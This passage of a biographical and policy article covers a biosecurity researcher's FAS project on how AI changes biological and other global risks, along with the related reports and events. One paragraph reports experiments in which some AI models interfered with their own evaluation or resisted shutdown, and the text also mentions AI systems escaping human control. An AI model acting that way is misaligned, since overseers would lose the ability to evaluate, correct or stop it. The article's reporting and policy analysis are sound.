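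He worked under Jon Wolfsthal, the director of Global Risk. His job was to help develop, organize and carry out FAS's work on preventing catastrophes. The announcement lists nuclear weapons, AI and national security, and space and other emerging technologies as core areas. It leaves out biology, which is odd given his doctorate in biodefense, although it also calls him a recognized expert in biosecurity.

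Most of his visible work there was on one project about how AI changes other global risks, funded by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank concerned with extreme risks from powerful technologies. The project held six roundtables, on nuclear command, biology, cybersecurity, military uses of AI, artificial general intelligence, and the links among them. In January 2026, FAS named Wolfsthal as the project's leader. By May, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), Lim was leading it and Wolfsthal was a former director, so Lim probably took over when Wolfsthal left.

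### The June 2025 roundtable

The biology roundtable took place at a Washington hotel on June 12, 2025. More than 50 people from universities, companies and government came to discuss the benefits and risks of AIxBio, the intersection of artificial intelligence and biology. They included representatives of Senator Chuck Schumer and Representative Chrissy Houlahan.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarizes the discussion in three findings. It doesn't attribute comments to individual speakers, so the findings are not evidence of Lim's own views.

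Participants thought that AI was changing biological risk in two ways. Chatbots could give many more people the knowledge to plan biological work and fix what goes wrong. Specialized biological design tools could let experts attempt more. A rule that helps with one problem may do little for the other, since better safeguards on a public chatbot won't restrain a government laboratory with its own software.

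The next finding was that nobody could measure uplift fast enough. Uplift is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do a biological task. One participant pointed out that the research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and used models from 2022. Uplift is especially hard to measure in biology because experiments vary from place to place and much of the skill is tacit. FAS's account of the meeting was also slow to appear, coming out seven months later.

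Participants also thought that governments and companies could reduce the risk without waiting for better measurements, by using several layers of defense. Safeguards in the AI model come first, then checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA, then systems that detect and respond to an outbreak. Each layer can fail. For example, BioWatch, a federal program to detect the release of biological agents in cities, often reacted to microbes that occur there naturally, and the false alarms undermined trust in it. FAS cites the White House's 2024 framework for screening DNA orders as a helpful policy, but it was already on hold when the roundtable met.

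FAS drew five policy options from the discussion and its own later analysis:

- The government could set up a program to measure uplift quickly and repeatedly.
- Congress could fund a longer research effort on uplift, including cheaper tests and real-world studies.
- The government could strengthen the screening of DNA orders and the customers who place them.
- AI developers could give users graduated access to sensitive biological capabilities and watch for suspicious use.
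- The executive branch could coordinate its scattered responsibilities and tell industry more clearly what it expects.

FAS notes that the participants did not necessarily endorse any of these. The two on measurement should be the easiest to agree on, because they are useful whether the danger is large or small. But they don't protect anyone by themselves, and a government could keep commissioning studies to put off the other three.

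### The two companion papers

Participants received three short papers before the meeting, which FAS printed in the January 2026 report. Lim wrote one. Hamza Chaudhry, who leads FLI's work on AI and national security, wrote about the risks, and Oliver Stephenson, an associate director at FAS who works on AI policy, wrote about the defenses. FLI was the funder and also Chaudhry's employer. FAS says the views are the authors' own, but the funder already had a position on AI risk.

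Chaudhry is more cautious in his paper than that might suggest. He worries that AI combined with automated laboratories could remove the need for hands-on skill, which has historically protected the public from amateurs. But he reports that when the research organization RAND had teams plan biological attacks, those with a chatbot did not produce significantly better plans than those with only the internet. OpenAI found at most a "mild uplift" from GPT-4, and it was not statistically significant. Neither result rules out an effect, and both concern early models.

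Stephenson describes how some of the defenses could fail. DNA suppliers compare orders with known dangerous sequences, so they might miss a harmful design that resembles none of them. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download can't take it back after discovering a problem. Few people understand both AI and biology well enough to design better protections. He also notes that in May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because of the model's improving knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects.

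### Lim's own paper

"Looking to the Future at the Bio x AI Risk Nexus" focuses more on how people argue about dangers than on the particular dangers. Lim begins by describing AI systems that can predict the shapes of proteins, and language models that match or exceed scientists with doctorates on one test of virology knowledge. He also describes cloud laboratories, where scientists can run some entire experiments remotely on automated equipment, and biofoundries, where they can test biological designs on a large scale. Lim argues that AI and biology are both dual use, and that together they could make the existing danger from biological weapons much worse. He doesn't estimate how much worse or work through an example.

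He then says that experts disagree about which risks are most likely and which to tackle first. Some fear that artificial general intelligence will end humanity, while others welcome the technology. In biology, some think biological weapons are inevitable, others think they remain very hard to make, and a third group partly agrees with both. For this split, Lim cites a 2011 article by Gregory Koblentz, his former supervisor.

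Lim attributes part of the disagreement to changing vocabulary. The word "biosecurity," for example, is used more and more broadly, so two people can argue over biosecurity priorities without disagreeing about any fact. He says less about a simpler cause of disagreement, the shortage of good measurements, which the roundtable discussed at length.

Next come the stories that governments and the public tell. Lim takes four about AI from a 2021 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center at Georgetown University:

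- Countries are in an arms race for AI supremacy.
- "Killer robots" will fight without human supervision.
- AI will replace human workers.
- AI will make the world economy enormously richer.

He also describes three views of biology. In one, it is a growing threat to human survival, a fear that COVID-19 and arguments over risky experiments have strengthened. In another, it is a cleaner way to manufacture things, and in the third, it is a major source of economic growth.

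These stories affect what officials are willing to pay for. Someone who believes in an arms race may see a safety test mainly as a delay. But the AI list doesn't fit Lim's own subject well, because none of its four stories is about a person using AI to make a biological weapon. The 2021 study came out before ChatGPT, and that fear had become more common by 2025.

Lim ends with three considerations for the future. One is that hype makes attention and funding rise and fall with experts' bold predictions about whether a new technology will favor attackers or defenders. He wants steady work on disease surveillance and AI safety assessments instead. This is good advice, and similar to what the panelists in CSR's 2020 webinar said about funding after anthrax and Ebola, but it doesn't help anyone tell which of today's warnings are hype. His other two considerations, that the technologies are neutral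 and that intent matters as much as capability, are more open to dispute.

### Are the tools neutral?

Lim calls biology, AI and their combination "value-neutral tools" and says people's intent determines the outcome. This seems right for a single user of a dual-use tool.

It works less well for a whole population. Suppose one person in a million wants to start an epidemic, and this proportion never changes. If 10,000 people have the necessary skill, there is about a 1 percent chance that any of them wants to. If a new tool gives the skill to ten million people, about ten of them will want to. These numbers are invented and assume that skill and malice are unrelated, but they show that a tool can increase the danger a thousandfold without making anybody more malicious. Wider access also means more accidents.

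The best reply is that wider access helps defenders too. Most of the ten million would use their skill for ordinary purposes, and some would develop vaccines or detect outbreaks early. If they reduced the harm from each attack by a larger factor than the number of attacks grew, the world would be safer. Vaccination, for example, greatly reduced the risk from polio without eliminating the virus, as the Federation of American Scientists points out.

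That reply is persuasive only if the defenders keep up, and they have the harder job. An attacker needs to succeed once, while a vaccine has to be developed, manufactured and given to millions of people. Calling a tool neutral doesn't establish which side will gain more from it. It also draws attention away from the developers, who decide what a model will refuse to do and who may use it. Those decisions can make one model much riskier than another that is equally capable.

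Lim makes one exception. If people lose control of AI systems, he writes, the tools "may operate with intent," and he thinks this needs more study. He mentions this only briefly, but it is a large exception, because a system with its own aims is hardly a neutral tool. The evidence that AI systems behave this way is limited and disputed. In *Converging Risks*, FAS describes controlled experiments in which some models with broad goals interfered with their own evaluation or resisted shutdown. Critics reply that the experiments were artificial and may have encouraged this behavior.

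### Does intent matter as much as capability?

*Converging Risks* includes a formula that expresses Lim's remaining point: threat equals intent times capability. Doubling either one doubles the threat, and if either is zero there is no threat, so in that sense they are equally important.

They may not be equally useful to a government deciding what to do, and much depends on whom it is worried about. Chaudhry writes that most attempts at biological attack by groups other than governments failed because the work was too complex. Those groups had the intent but lacked the capability, which AI might supply. A state with trained scientists and money may already be able to build a weapon, so its choice depends much more on military doctrine and on whether its leaders regard such weapons as acceptable. Lim's advice to watch doctrine, strategy and social norms is much better suited to states than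 to a lone attacker.

Intent is also harder to observe. An AI lab can test each new model before release, but it has no similar test for what millions of people intend. Lim had faced the same difficulty when he interviewed members of community labs. The two factors may not be independent, because someone who had dismissed an attack as impossible might reconsider after an AI model made it look feasible.

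In Lim's defense, controls on capability are imperfect, since people copy models across borders and find ways around their safeguards. Many trained biologists could already do serious harm, and almost none try, so restraint must be protecting the public to some extent. A policy based only on capability would neglect that restraint and might weaken it, for instance by treating every biologist as a suspect. These are good reasons to study intent, but they don't show that it deserves equal attention in every case.

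### The picture in 2026

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Yoshua Bengio led with contributions from about 100 experts, is more worrying than the early studies Chaudhry cited. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a set of notes on the report by an author at the University of Virginia, lists several changes. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology lab protocols. Researchers used AI to design a substantially modified virus that infects bacteria, not people. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released models with extra biological safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make weapons.

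According to the notes, the o3 score is a sign that AI now provides the tacit knowledge that used to take years in a laboratory to acquire. The score doesn't show that much. Advising on a failed experiment is a skill, and the advice would help a novice, but the novice would still have to carry it out. FAS says in *Converging Risks* that a high score on a virology test doesn't necessarily show that a model can help someone do harmful work. Lim had cited such a test in his own paper a year earlier, without that warning.

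A cautious company would add safeguards while it was still unsure whether its models provided uplift, so the safeguards don't prove uplift either. But in early 2024 researchers were reporting little or no benefit from chatbots, and by 2026 three leading developers thought the possibility of uplift serious enough to restrict their products. FAS took a middle position in May 2026, writing that AI was lowering informational barriers in biology but that the experimental obstacles remained significant.

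Lim's account of fast-moving technology fits this well. His claim of neutrality looks weaker, because makers of the specialized tools differ widely in how they protect them. According to the *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* notes, 23 percent of the highest-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and 61.5 percent of those are fully open source, so about one in seven of the top tools is both risky and freely available. Only 3 percent of the 375 tools surveyed had any safeguards. The graduated access that FAS proposed after the roundtable can't do much about software that people have already downloaded.

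### The final report and the summit

*Converging Risks*, which FAS released in May 2026, argues that AI connects dangers that governments have handled separately. Both its title and its subject recall the CSR lab where Lim had been deputy director. A team produced the report, so its arguments are not necessarily Lim's.

The report does cover the assumptions behind the debate, which also interest Lim. It sorts opinion into three camps: people who think AI is overhyped, people who see a powerful but normal technology, and people who expect increasingly autonomous systems that may escape control. It improves on Lim's paper by raising two questions about each policy proposal: what evidence would support or challenge it, and whether that evidence would arrive in time to change course. Policymakers can use those questions to test the stories that Lim only listed.

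FAS said in January that the project would end with a global summit in spring 2026. The summit seems to have become two events in Washington on May 20, an afternoon forum on Capitol Hill and an evening gala. FAS's registration page, *AI x Global Risk Gala*, calls the evening a "Summit Gala," and FAS's *AI & Global Risk Capitol Hill Forum* (2026) lists Lim among the "summit participants."

The gala certainly took place. More than 200 people came to the International Spy Museum, according to a later account by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), and the organizers presented the report and gave awards to the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, two senators and others. No public account confirms that the forum went ahead. FAS planned it under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it.

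Lim led the project that the gala celebrated, and FAS listed him among those expected at both events. It is not known whether he attended or what he did there. The press release from the Federation of American Scientists (2026) quotes FAS's chief executive, its chief scientist and the head of FLI, but doesn't mention Lim.

### His present position

Lim no longer works at the Federation of American Scientists. His profile on its site lists him as a former associate director but doesn't include when or why he left. The May 2026 report and event pages still listed him as associate director, so he probably left during or after that month, around the time the FLI project ended.

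Outdated biographies from CSPO at Arizona State University and on the unfinished Hertz Foundation page still list him as an associate director on the Global Risk team. Both repeat an older version of the FAS profile almost word for word, so they are not independent evidence that he stayed.

According to the same FAS profile, he is a visiting scholar in Arizona State's College of Global Futures. He has had a visiting post at the university since at least December 2023, when he listed it as his affiliation on the gain-of-function article. Visiting posts are often part-time or unpaid, so this may not be his main job. Web searches for his name turn up no newer employer, though he may have one he hasn't announced.
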